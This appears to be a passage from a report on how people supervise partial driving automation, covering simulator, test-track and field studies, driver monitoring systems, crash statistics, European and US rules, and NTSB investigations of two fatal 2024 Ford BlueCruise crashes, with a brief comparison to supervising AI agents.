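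The group with simulated hearing loss performed about as well as the others. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Earplugs also cannot reproduce the habits of someone who has been deaf for years and may scan the road more. Some participants had trouble feeling the seat vibrate, while others found the same vibration strong. A car that relies on vibration to warn a deaf driver should therefore let the driver adjust the vibration's strength and should always add a visual signal.

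Cars could also adapt their takeover requests to what the driver is doing. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) reports two simulator studies of which settings suit which situations. One, with 37 people, compared requests made 4, 8 and 12 seconds ahead. The other, with 29, compared a warning in the driver's line of sight with one on a tablet beside the wheel. The researchers varied the road and the side task and measured reaction times, eye movements, brain activity and workload.

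They propose longer time budgets and a display in the line of sight for take-overs that are not dangerous but happen in complex surroundings. They propose shorter budgets and the lower display for dangerous events in simple surroundings. The second recommendation needs caution because a shorter budget gives slow drivers less time when a late response causes a crash. The studies compared fixed settings, so they do not show that changing the warnings from moment to moment would be safer. Drivers might find such warnings harder to learn. Neither study tested vibration.

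### Sharing the steering wheel

A force on the steering wheel can show a direction more clearly than a buzz, because the driver feels the wheel start to turn the correct way. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the car steer through the same wheel at the same time, so the driver feels the car's force and the car responds to the driver's. The engineers David Abbink, Mark Mulder and Erwin Boer helped develop this approach as an alternative to switching between full automation and manual driving.

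In a simple version, the car calculates the steering angle it would choose and pulls the wheel towards it like a spring:

car's turning force = stiffness × (angle the car would choose − actual angle)

Suppose the car would turn the wheel to 10 degrees, the driver is holding it at 4 degrees, and the stiffness is 0.2 newton metres per degree. The car then pulls with 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 newton metres, which feels like a weight of about 600 grams hanging from the rim. A driver who agrees can relax and let the wheel turn, while one who has seen a cyclist that the car failed to detect can easily hold it where it is. With five times the stiffness, the driver would have to resist the equivalent of about 3 kilograms. The stiffness therefore sets how much authority the car has. The driver may not notice the car's advice if the stiffness is too low, and may struggle to overrule a mistake if it is too high.

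Pandey summarises several simulator experiments on steering support. In one from 2008, young drivers with the support kept larger safety margins in bends and made fewer, smoother corrections. Older drivers later showed similar benefits, although the researchers worried about how much force drivers used on the wheel. In other experiments, lane-keeping improved during lane changes.

Mulder and Abbink (2011) ran the most informative experiment for supervision, in which they made the steering support fail. Drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 21.2% of cases when steering by hand and in 15.2% with working support. When the system malfunctioned, they hit it in 64.7% of cases with steering support and in 100% under full automation. Having their hands on the wheel allowed drivers to correct about a third of the failures, but they still hit the obstacle three times as often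 with faulty support as with none. On these figures, support reduces collisions overall only if it fails in fewer than about one in eight such emergencies, since (21.2 − 15.2)/(64.7 − 15.2) = 0.12.

Drivers can also come to depend on steering support. A 2015 experiment by Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter compared a system that guided the wheel continuously with one that acted only when the car strayed too far from its path. Continuous guidance kept the car in its lane better, and drivers preferred it. But when it suddenly stopped, their steering showed *after-effects*, which are changes carried over from driving with the support.

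For example, if holding the car in a bend takes 3 newton metres and the system supplies 2, the driver could get used to supplying only 1. When the support disappears, the driver would at first still supply 1, and the car would run wide. A system that acts only near the edge of the lane leaves the normal steering to the driver, so there is less to relearn. Fading the support out over several seconds would let the driver feel the load increase. Some drivers also go faster when the system helps them steer, which offsets part of the safety benefit.

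Shared control works only when the driver's hands are on the wheel, so it cannot alert someone who is reading in a Level 3 car. It is better suited to Level 2 driving and to the first half-minute after a take-over, when Merat's participants were still steering unevenly.

### False alarms

In the experiments by Petermeijer and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues, participants received a takeover request every few minutes, and every request was genuine. Dangerous events are so rare on real roads that nearly all the warnings from even an accurate system can be false alarms.

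Suppose a system catches 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in one of every 1,000 safe minutes. If a hazard occurs in one minute out of 100,000, the share of alarms that are right is:

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

In 100,000 minutes of driving, the system will almost certainly detect the one real hazard, but it will also raise about 100 false alarms. A person who drives for an hour a day would get a false alarm about every 17 days and a real one less than once in four years.

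Catching every hazard instead of 99% would make almost no difference to this share. To raise it, the designer has to cut false alarms, which with the same sensors means missing more hazards. Signal detection theory gives the exchange rate, assuming that the evidence follows normal curves with equal spread:

| False alarms | Hazards caught | Alarms that are right | Time between false alarms, at an hour's driving a day |
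|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 safe minutes | 99% | 1% | 17 days |
| 1 in 10,000 safe minutes | 96% | 9% | 5.5 months |
| 1 in 100,000 safe minutes | 88% | 47% | 4.6 years |

Which row is best depends on how false alarms affect the driver. The psychologist James Bliss and colleagues found in the 1990s that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true. A driver who did this with the system in the top row would ignore nearly every alarm, including the real one. Looking up takes little effort, so most drivers would probably respond more often than that, but they might look up more slowly or without getting ready to brake. Some drivers switch off alarms that annoy them, as Chu and colleagues note, and then get no warnings at all.

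One remedy is to match the strength of the warning to the danger. Pandey describes a 2004 experiment by Lee and colleagues that compared graded alerts, which strengthen as the threat grows, with a single alarm that goes off when the threat passes a limit. People trusted the graded alerts more and found a vibrating seat less annoying than a sound. A system can give a gentle vibration early, because a false one disturbs the driver little, and sound a loud alarm only when the evidence of danger is stronger. Wang and colleagues cite similar results for two-stage warnings, which improved situation awareness and reduced stress during take-overs.

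Limiting when a warning can sound also helps. If hazards occur in one of every 1,000 minutes in heavy traffic, about half the warnings from the system in the top row would be correct. A designer could use that setting in heavy traffic and require stronger evidence before warning on an empty motorway, but the system would then miss more of the rare hazards there.

These experiments all involved vehicles, not AI agents. A watch could vibrate when an agent is waiting for approval, but responding half a second sooner matters little if the agent will wait for an hour. The vibration also cannot convey what the command will do, which is usually harder for the supervisor to work out than noticing the request. A watch that vibrated for every action would raise mostly false alarms, because so few of the actions in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible.

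## Test-track and road studies of drivers using automation

In almost all the simulator experiments, the car asked the driver to take over, but a Level 2 car often fails without warning. Researchers can stage such a failure in a real car on a test track. On public roads, they can record whether drivers are watching the road.

### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested how 106 drivers responded when a very reliable car met something it could not handle, in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. The main result concerns 76 of these drivers. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later analysed the video recordings of those 76 in more detail, in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

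Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a rural test road near Gothenburg, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. The researchers had told participants to supervise the car throughout and to step in for things like potholes and objects in the lane. Sixty participants had classroom training on the automation's limits, and the other 16 had written instructions. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often received a reminder.

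Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish about 60 metres away. Participants could have seen the object earlier, from a crest 11 seconds away, before the vehicle ahead hid it again. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver. A car braking hard, at 7.5 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop from 70 km/h, so drivers had about 1.8 seconds to start braking, or slightly longer to start steering around the object.

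Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of those who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and a third never touched the wheel.

| Group | Drivers | Hit the object |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep their hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Could take their hands off | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the inflatable car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
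| Met the bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| Reported high trust in the car | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Reported medium or low trust | 30 | 0 |

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers' expectations. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said they had thought the car would act, despite the instructions. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the object but misunderstood what they needed to do about it. Someone driving manually brakes when the image of an obstacle grows fast enough. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who trust the automation let the image grow further because they are waiting for the car to respond. Drivers with high trust typically began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust.

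Participants rated their trust only after the event, when those who had crashed had a reason to say that the car should have stopped. High trust was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 drivers with high trust avoided the object. Attention before the event also seems to have mattered, as 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little of the previous half-hour looking at the road ahead. They were looking at the critical moment, but may have had less sense of how the car was behaving.

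About the same proportion of drivers hit the inflatable car as hit the bag of rubbish, even though the bag might not have seemed worth avoiding. The track had no other traffic, and participants knew they were in a study, which may have made them less cautious than on a public road.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no significant difference to when they steered. The requirement may matter more when the car steers wrongly, because a driver holding the wheel can resist at once. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which a car drifted out of its lane without warning. Drivers corrected the drift more successfully if the car had required them to put their hands on the wheel whenever they ignored reminders to look up.

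### The same obstacle after a request

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It’s about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, repeated the scenario with the inflatable car and 48 Volvo employees, none of whom crashed. This time, 33 of them used a simulated Level 3 system and could read or use a phone. They received a take-over request either 18 or 9 seconds before their car would reach the inflatable one. The other 15 used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance but leaves the steering to the driver, and received no request.

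| Average result | Request 18 s ahead | Request 9 s ahead | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand on the wheel, after the request | 2.7 s | 2.7 s | – |
| Automation switched off, after the request | 5.0 s | 4.4 s | – |
| Drivers who saw the object before the vehicle ahead moved | 12 of 16 | 6 of 17 | 15 of 15 |
| Started steering, before reaching the object | 3.2 s | 2.5 s | 2.8 s |

Drivers took about the same time to get ready however early the request came, so those with more notice had longer to look at the road. The manoeuvres were also gentler than in Gold's simulator experiment. Automation at least doubled peak acceleration there, but here drivers with nine seconds' notice reached only about 1.2 times the peak acceleration of the cruise-control group. These drivers had already taken over when the object appeared, whereas Gold's received the request as the crash came into view.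 A real car could give such early notice only if it had information about an obstacle that its driver could not yet see, for example from another vehicle's radio message.

Three drivers in the 18-second group took ten seconds or more to switch the automation off. One had a phone and a notebook, and both feet up on the seat. The other two failed at their first attempt to hold down the two buttons on the steering wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues think these three might have crashed with only nine seconds' notice. Three out of 33 is 9%, well above the 1.2% estimated earlier from simulator data for drivers who had been reading. The buttons explain some of the difference, because most simulators let drivers take over by steering or braking.

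For Level 2, the cruise-control group is the most useful comparison. These drivers had no warning either, but all of them said they had understood that they needed to act. They had been steering for half an hour and had no reason to think the car would steer for them. But the group was small. Even if one such driver in ten would crash, a group of 15 would have no crashes about a fifth of the time. The participants also differed from those in the earlier experiment, so part of the improvement may not be due to who was steering.

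### Attention over weeks of ordinary driving

Owners use these systems for years, far longer than a half-hour test drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded volunteers driving for a month in cars fitted with cameras.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, its Level 2 system. At first they were about as attentive with the system as without it. After a month with it, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the figures IIHS published after correcting errors in how researchers had coded the video. A ratio of 17 can result from a very low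 starting rate, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

In the original analysis, the same drivers were less likely to be disengaged when using adaptive cruise control than when driving manually. That fits the test-track result, although only four of the ten drivers still used cruise control alone once they knew both systems.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) found a similar pattern in a later study of 29 people with the same model, who ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist on. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. In the first two groups, distraction increased in the second half of the month. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. It had the newest attention reminders, but the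 researchers had also recruited frequent motorway drivers for it, so the study cannot show whether the new reminders helped.

Drivers using partial automation also took their eyes off the road more often and for longer in four studies cited by Cicchino (2024) in *Convenience or safety system?*. In an IIHS survey described in CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*, regular users of systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla said they were more likely to eat or text with the system on.

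Some of this difference may come from when drivers choose to use the system. A driver on a quiet, straight motorway may switch on the automation and pick up a phone because both seem safe there, and might have picked up the phone anyway. Similarly, *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* notes that videos of sleeping drivers cannot show whether they would also have fallen asleep while driving by hand, in which case the automation may have prevented a crash. The study compared automated driving with a carefully matched control condition and found less evidence of fatigue from automation than the videos and some earlier research suggest.

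Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked the federal road-safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 cases can't be used to calculate how often drivers fall asleep, because nobody knows how many stayed awake. But a system that monitors drivers should not let them sleep long enough for a passer-by to film them.

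### How a car checks whether its driver is attending

A *driver monitoring system* infers a driver's attention from sensor measurements. The simplest version uses a torque sensor in the steering column, which detects the twisting force of a hand on the wheel. A hand resting lightly may produce too little force to detect, and a driver looking at a phone can pass the check by briefly nudging the wheel.

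A camera gives better information. It usually points at the driver's face and uses infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the eyes and other features and estimates which way the head is turned and, if the pupils are visible, where the eyes are pointing. It then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the road ahead, a mirror, the central screen or the driver's lap. Software that uses only head direction can miss a driver who faces forward but glances down at a phone.

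Drivers have to look at their mirrors and instruments, so the system also needs a timer that triggers a reminder when the gaze has been outside the permitted zones for too long. In the Volvo track experiments, a person in the back seat did this by watching a video of the driver. Both repeated short glances away and single long ones led to reminders. Some participants also received a separate reminder after five seconds without their hands on the wheel, and a stronger one after ten.

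If the driver does not respond, the alerts escalate. The 2020 Tesla Model 3 in another IIHS study first showed an icon, a written message and a flashing blue light. It then added louder and more visible alarms. Finally, it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot, its Level 2 system, for the rest of the trip. At the time, the car relied only on a torque sensor.

Fourteen people who had never used such a system drove a car with Autopilot for a month. They covered about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough. They usually responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lock-out, 12 of them for the same driver.

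| Change from the first week to the fourth | |
|---|---|
| First reminders, per 1,000 miles | 26% more |
| Warnings that escalated | 64% fewer |

The drivers had learned how the timer worked. If they had simply become more attentive, both numbers should have fallen. During alerts and in the ten seconds before and after them, the drivers looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first. They also let go of the wheel sooner once the alert stopped. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 14 drivers and one of them caused most of the lock-outs, but the recordings show directly what people did with their eyes and hands.

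IIHS concludes that escalating alerts are very effective at changing what drivers do. It also concludes that shorter lapses are probably safer than long ones, but that frequent short lapses may leave drivers too little time in between to understand the traffic.

Checking that a driver's hands are on the wheel can also cause the kind of unplanned take-over the check is meant to prevent. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes interviews in which one Tesla driver described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car switched the system off. Another found it hard to show that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot.

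A camera makes the nudging trick much less useful, but it would not have identified the problem in the Volvo experiment, because the drivers who crashed were looking straight at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and, for those who had to hold the wheel, their hands on it, but no sensor measured whether they expected to act.

A car might do better by tracking a driver's habits over the whole trip. The Volvo recordings contained three warning signs of a crash in the half-hour before the obstacle appeared: looking at the road less than other drivers, keeping the gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. A car could use these signs to decide when to switch its automation off. But researchers identified the signs after the crashes, so they would need to test whether the signs also predict crashes among new drivers.

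Victor and colleagues recommend the more basic change of designing cars either to cope without the driver or to make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge, by sharing the steering with them. Haptic shared control does the latter, whereas hands-free Level 2 systems let drivers stop steering. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first manoeuvre significantly later with a hands-off system than when driving by hand.

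### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Even if drivers get distracted while using a system, its steady steering and safe following distance might prevent more crashes than the distraction causes. Cicchino tested this by comparing crash rates per mile for cars with different equipment, using police reports from 17 US states.

Nearly all the cars with partial automation also had other safety features, which complicates the comparison. Automatic emergency braking stops a car that is about to hit something, and lane departure prevention steers it back when it drifts. Emergency braking alone roughly halved rear-end crashes for the Nissan Rogue. Cicchino therefore compared cars that had both partial automation and these features with cars that had only the features. The analysis adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and gender. It counted only crashes that partial automation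 might prevent, in which a car ran into the vehicle ahead or left its lane unintentionally.

| Crash rate with partial automation, relative to the safety features alone (95% confidence interval) | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end crashes | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departures | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departures | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

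Nissan's ratio of 0.74 in the first column means 26% fewer crashes, but something about the cars or their owners other than the system probably explains the difference. It was at least as large on slow roads, where people rarely use the system and it works only when following another vehicle. Better headlights are one possible explanation, because the motorway difference in lane departures was larger in the dark. People who pay for the option may also drive more carefully.

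The two groups may also drive on different roads. Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on motorways. Suppose two equally safe drivers each cover 10,000 miles, one with 8,000 on motorways and the other with 5,000. Per mile of total driving, the first will have 60% more motorway crashes and 60% fewer crashes elsewhere. If owners of the Nissan system drove more on motorways, the study would understate any benefit on motorways and show a false benefit on slow roads. Cicchino's conclusion that there is "no convincing evidence" of fewer crashes is therefore sound, but the study does not show that the benefit is zero.

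A small benefit would also be hard to detect because the records show only which cars had the system, not whether it was on. In a study of General Motors cars that Cicchino cites, drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the cars that had it. In the rest, they had it on for 40% of their miles on suitable roads. If a system was on 40% of the time and prevented a fifth of the crashes that would have happened during that time, it would lower the total by only 8%, well within the uncertainty of the BMW estimate. The possible gain for road safety as a whole is small in any case, because only 6% of the crashes US police recorded in 2021 were of these types and happened on interstate motorways.

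Insurance data also show no clear safety benefit from partial automation. The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, found that BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. The reduction was 25% for cars that also had adaptive cruise control, and lane centring brought no further improvement. The benefit of cruise control is doubtful, however, because BMW gave those cars a more capable emergency-braking system. IIHS (2024) compares partial automation to heated seats, a convenience rather than a safety technology. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports a newer finding from the same institute, again a 13% reduction in property-damage claims, but this too is for emergency braking.

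Manufacturers have published more favourable numbers. Tesla has reported much lower crash rates with Autopilot on than without it, but drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which are safer than other roads. In 2021, US interstates carried 26% of all miles driven and had 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate was less than a third of the rate on other roads. A system that had no effect would seem to prevent two-thirds of crashes if people used it only on interstates and compared it with driving elsewhere. Goodall (2024, cited by Cicchino) adjusted Tesla's figures for motorway driving and found that the two crash rates were closer than Tesla had reported.

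Tesla's evidence for European regulators compared cars that its own engineers drove using Full Self-Driving with cars that ordinary owners drove by hand, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. The engineers covered at most hundreds of thousands of miles, too few to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted events such as hard braking and horn use instead. Tesla states in its own notes that the results are not "causal estimates".

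Hard braking is a poor substitute for crashes in studying inattention, because a driver who has not noticed a hazard does not brake hard. The General Motors study found less hard braking with Super Cruise on, which may mean that the system avoids risky situations or that drivers missed hazards. Another study Cicchino cites found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise.

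According to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW said in June 2026 that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) with the software "without any relevant incidents". At the US average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about 0.16 deaths would be expected over that distance with manual driving, so there would probably be none with or without the software. Less serious crashes would be more informative, but it is unclear which ones RDW counted as "relevant".

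Better evidence would come from records of when the system was on, on which roads, and what happened. The United States has only one national requirement to report crashes involving driving automation, according to a letter from IIHS (2026) to the federal regulator. Such records can reveal large effects. For example, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. Those cars have no driver to supervise them, so the result is of little use for judging Level 2 systems.

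### Safety ratings and the European rules

IIHS began rating the safeguards of partial automation in March 2024. It looks for systems that monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, escalate alerts quickly and in more than one form, and lock out drivers who keep ignoring them. It also expects emergency braking and lane departure prevention to stay on while the automation is in use. In the first round, only Lexus's Teammate earned "acceptable", the second-highest grade, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated "marginal".

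Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, started rating driver assistance in 2020. It grades how well a car steers, controls its speed, keeps the driver engaged and responds when the driver's attention lapses. Ratings can influence buyers and manufacturers, but a car with a poor rating can still go on sale.

UN Regulation 171, which is binding in the countries that apply it, covers "driver control assistance systems", the United Nations' term for advanced Level 2 systems. Older European rules let a driver keep both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before a sound. Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě* (2024), a Czech report on the new rules, describes a warning after about five seconds, followed by a sound or vibration if the driver does not respond. The car may block a driver who relies too much on the system from switching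 it on again. Manufacturers must collect data on their systems and report to the authorities every year.

A warning after five seconds is a large improvement for a driver absorbed in a phone, but the Volvo drivers had only three seconds between seeing the obstacle and reaching it. A driver who looked down just as the vehicle ahead moved over could crash before the first warning. The strict limit on hands-off time is also hard to justify from the obstacle experiment, where holding the wheel made no difference, but the experiment in which the car drifted out of its lane gives it some support.

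Hands-free systems have reached European roads partly through an exemption for technology that existing rules do not fully cover. Ford used the exemption for BlueCruise, which works only on certain motorways, and BMW also has approval for a hands-free motorway system. Tesla's system works on many more kinds of road, including city streets. RDW provisionally approved it under the same exemption in April 2026, and SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) lists 11 other countries that have accepted the approval, including Italy, Belgium and Denmark. After Germany's transport ministry objected to the name Full Self-Driving, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

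A cabin camera checks that the driver is watching the road and records a "strike" against anyone who looks away during a manoeuvre. Some countries let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but Italy does not. Sweden's transport administration objected to a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Tesla has since agreed with Germany to cap the excess at 10%.

EU countries may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve the system across the EU, according to *Q&A* (2026), a briefing by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Germany has said it will vote in favour, while France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands. If the vote fails, the Netherlands must withdraw its approval within six months.

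ETSC wants governments to reject the proposal. It argues that the safety data are insufficient and that RDW has published neither its test criteria nor its results, so outsiders cannot check how well drivers supervised the car. It knows of no earlier proposal under this exemption that the committee has rejected. If the proposal passes, the European Commission must work to adapt Regulation 171 to the Tesla system, which could change the requirements for every other manufacturer.

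## Crash investigations

In the Volvo track experiment, some drivers hit an inflatable car that their own car had not responded to. In early 2024, two American drivers hit real cars in much the same way, at motorway speed. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from the cars' recordings. The report is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, which can recommend safety measures but cannot impose them.

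In both crashes, the driver was using BlueCruise in hands-free mode in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. The crashes killed three people and left both Ford drivers with minor injuries.

### San Antonio, February 2024

On the evening of 24 February, a man was driving a Ford home to Houston, following directions on its central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane of the motorway. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

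The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the Ford needed 74 metres to stop, so its driver had about 9.6 seconds before needing to brake. Recognising that the Honda was stationary would have taken some of that time, because at that speed the growth of its image becomes noticeable only about four seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, which should have helped. A driver ahead of the Ford remembered no lights but still saw the Honda in time to change lanes.

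The Ford's records show what its driver was doing:

| Time before impact | Driver |
|---|---|
| 29 s | Receives an alert after looking away for at least 5 seconds |
| 8 s | Receives another alert after looking away for at least 5 seconds |
| 5.0–3.6 s | Looks at the central screen |
| 3.6–3.2 s | Looks at the road |
| 3.2–1.6 s | Looks at the central screen |
| 1.6–1.2 s | Looks at the road |
| 1.2–0.2 s | Looks at the central screen |
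| 0.2–0 s | Looks at the road |

In the last five seconds before impact, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second. To stop in time, he had to start braking at least 2.2 seconds before impact, so only the 0.4-second glance that began 3.6 seconds before impact could have helped. The NTSB cites an experiment in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard. People who were shown each scene briefly failed to notice sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time.

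The NTSB added the recorded glances to the lapses that triggered the two alerts, and estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But most of the earlier lapse must have happened before those 30 seconds began, so the records account for only 10 to 13 seconds of looking away in that period. The true figure could be higher, because the records do not show where he was looking for much of the remaining time.

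The car classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact. BlueCruise issued an alert only after a driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds out of every five and never receive an alert. The alert eight seconds before impact evidently made this driver look up, because the car issued no further alerts, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again.

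### Philadelphia, March 2024

At 3:16 in the morning on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was travelling in a Ford through motorway roadworks at 72 mph, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed both men. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. Her speed left her much less time to react. The road layout gave a clear view of the Elantra from about 160 metres. A driver who then braked hard would have had 2.9 seconds to react at 72 mph, compared with 6.6 seconds at 45 mph. Another car swerved around the stopped vehicles just before the crash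 and may have blocked her view for part of that time.

The car recorded her as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a photograph from the monitoring camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators seated another driver in the same position in the same model and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. Its camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see anything between the wheel and the windscreen.

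The NTSB describes the driver's phone use only as likely, because it could not examine her phone and her phone records show no call or text message at the moment of the crash. This crash is also weaker evidence about automation than the San Antonio crash, because drunk, speeding drivers also hit stopped cars when driving manually. The San Antonio driver showed no signs of intoxication and knew his car well.

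Euro NCAP's current requirements for a top rating address both faults in Ford's monitoring:

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted together | Count as distraction after 10 s in any 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

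The longer reset would probably have mattered most in San Antonio, because none of the driver's last three glances at the road would have restarted the count. But the requirements are newer than the cars. Even a perfect eye tracker also cannot detect whether a drunk driver understands what she sees.

### Why the cars did not brake

Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. At long range, its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking for nothing could cause a rear-end crash. Ford accepted more misses at high speed in exchange for fewer false alarms. The owner's manual has general warnings about the system but does not mention this limit.

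Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that works at any speed, but it brakes only when the radar and camera together give the highest of six confidence levels. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark. Drivers therefore had to spot such vehicles themselves, because the car was likely to miss them and give no warning.

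The Ford model in the Philadelphia crash had done well in safety tests, but in those tests it approached stopped cars at no more than 50 mph. The NTSB concluded that if the Ford had been traveling at 45 mph, it would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

Emergency braking that meets a new US standard would help even when the person supervising the car isn't watching the road. The standard, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires the system to avoid a stationary vehicle entirely at up to 62 mph, including at night. The system must also brake at up to 90 mph, but the standard doesn't specify by how much. The NTSB calculates that a car at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph. In a study it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision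 was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring system add up short glances away from the road, recognise when a driver is looking at a phone in line with the road, and time its alerts to keep such lapses short. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on. Drivers can currently switch the braking off, although neither of these drivers had. Ford's speed-limit assistance should also be stricter, because drivers can set it to allow 20 mph above the limit and can use BlueCruise without it.

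The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to require similar monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. It also wants those cars to record what their automation was doing before a crash and to notify the manufacturer afterwards. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds. In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) requested replies within 90 days.

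Ford publicly promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration" and noted that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). In the fuller statement published by CarPro, Ford also calls alcohol "a key factor in these incidents".

Jamieson and Skraaning's broader definition of automation failure would include these crashes, although Ford is right that nothing malfunctioned. Alcohol is also a poor explanation for the Ford driver's behavior in San Antonio, because the person with alcohol in his blood was in the stopped Honda.

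### Earlier crashes

The NTSB has investigated crashes like these since 2016. Three earlier cases involved different errors by the car and different kinds of supervisor:

| Crash | What the car did | What the supervisor was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 | A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the road | The steering sensor detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in 37 minutes |
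| Mountain View, California, 2018 | A Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane into a barrier | Playing a game on a phone |
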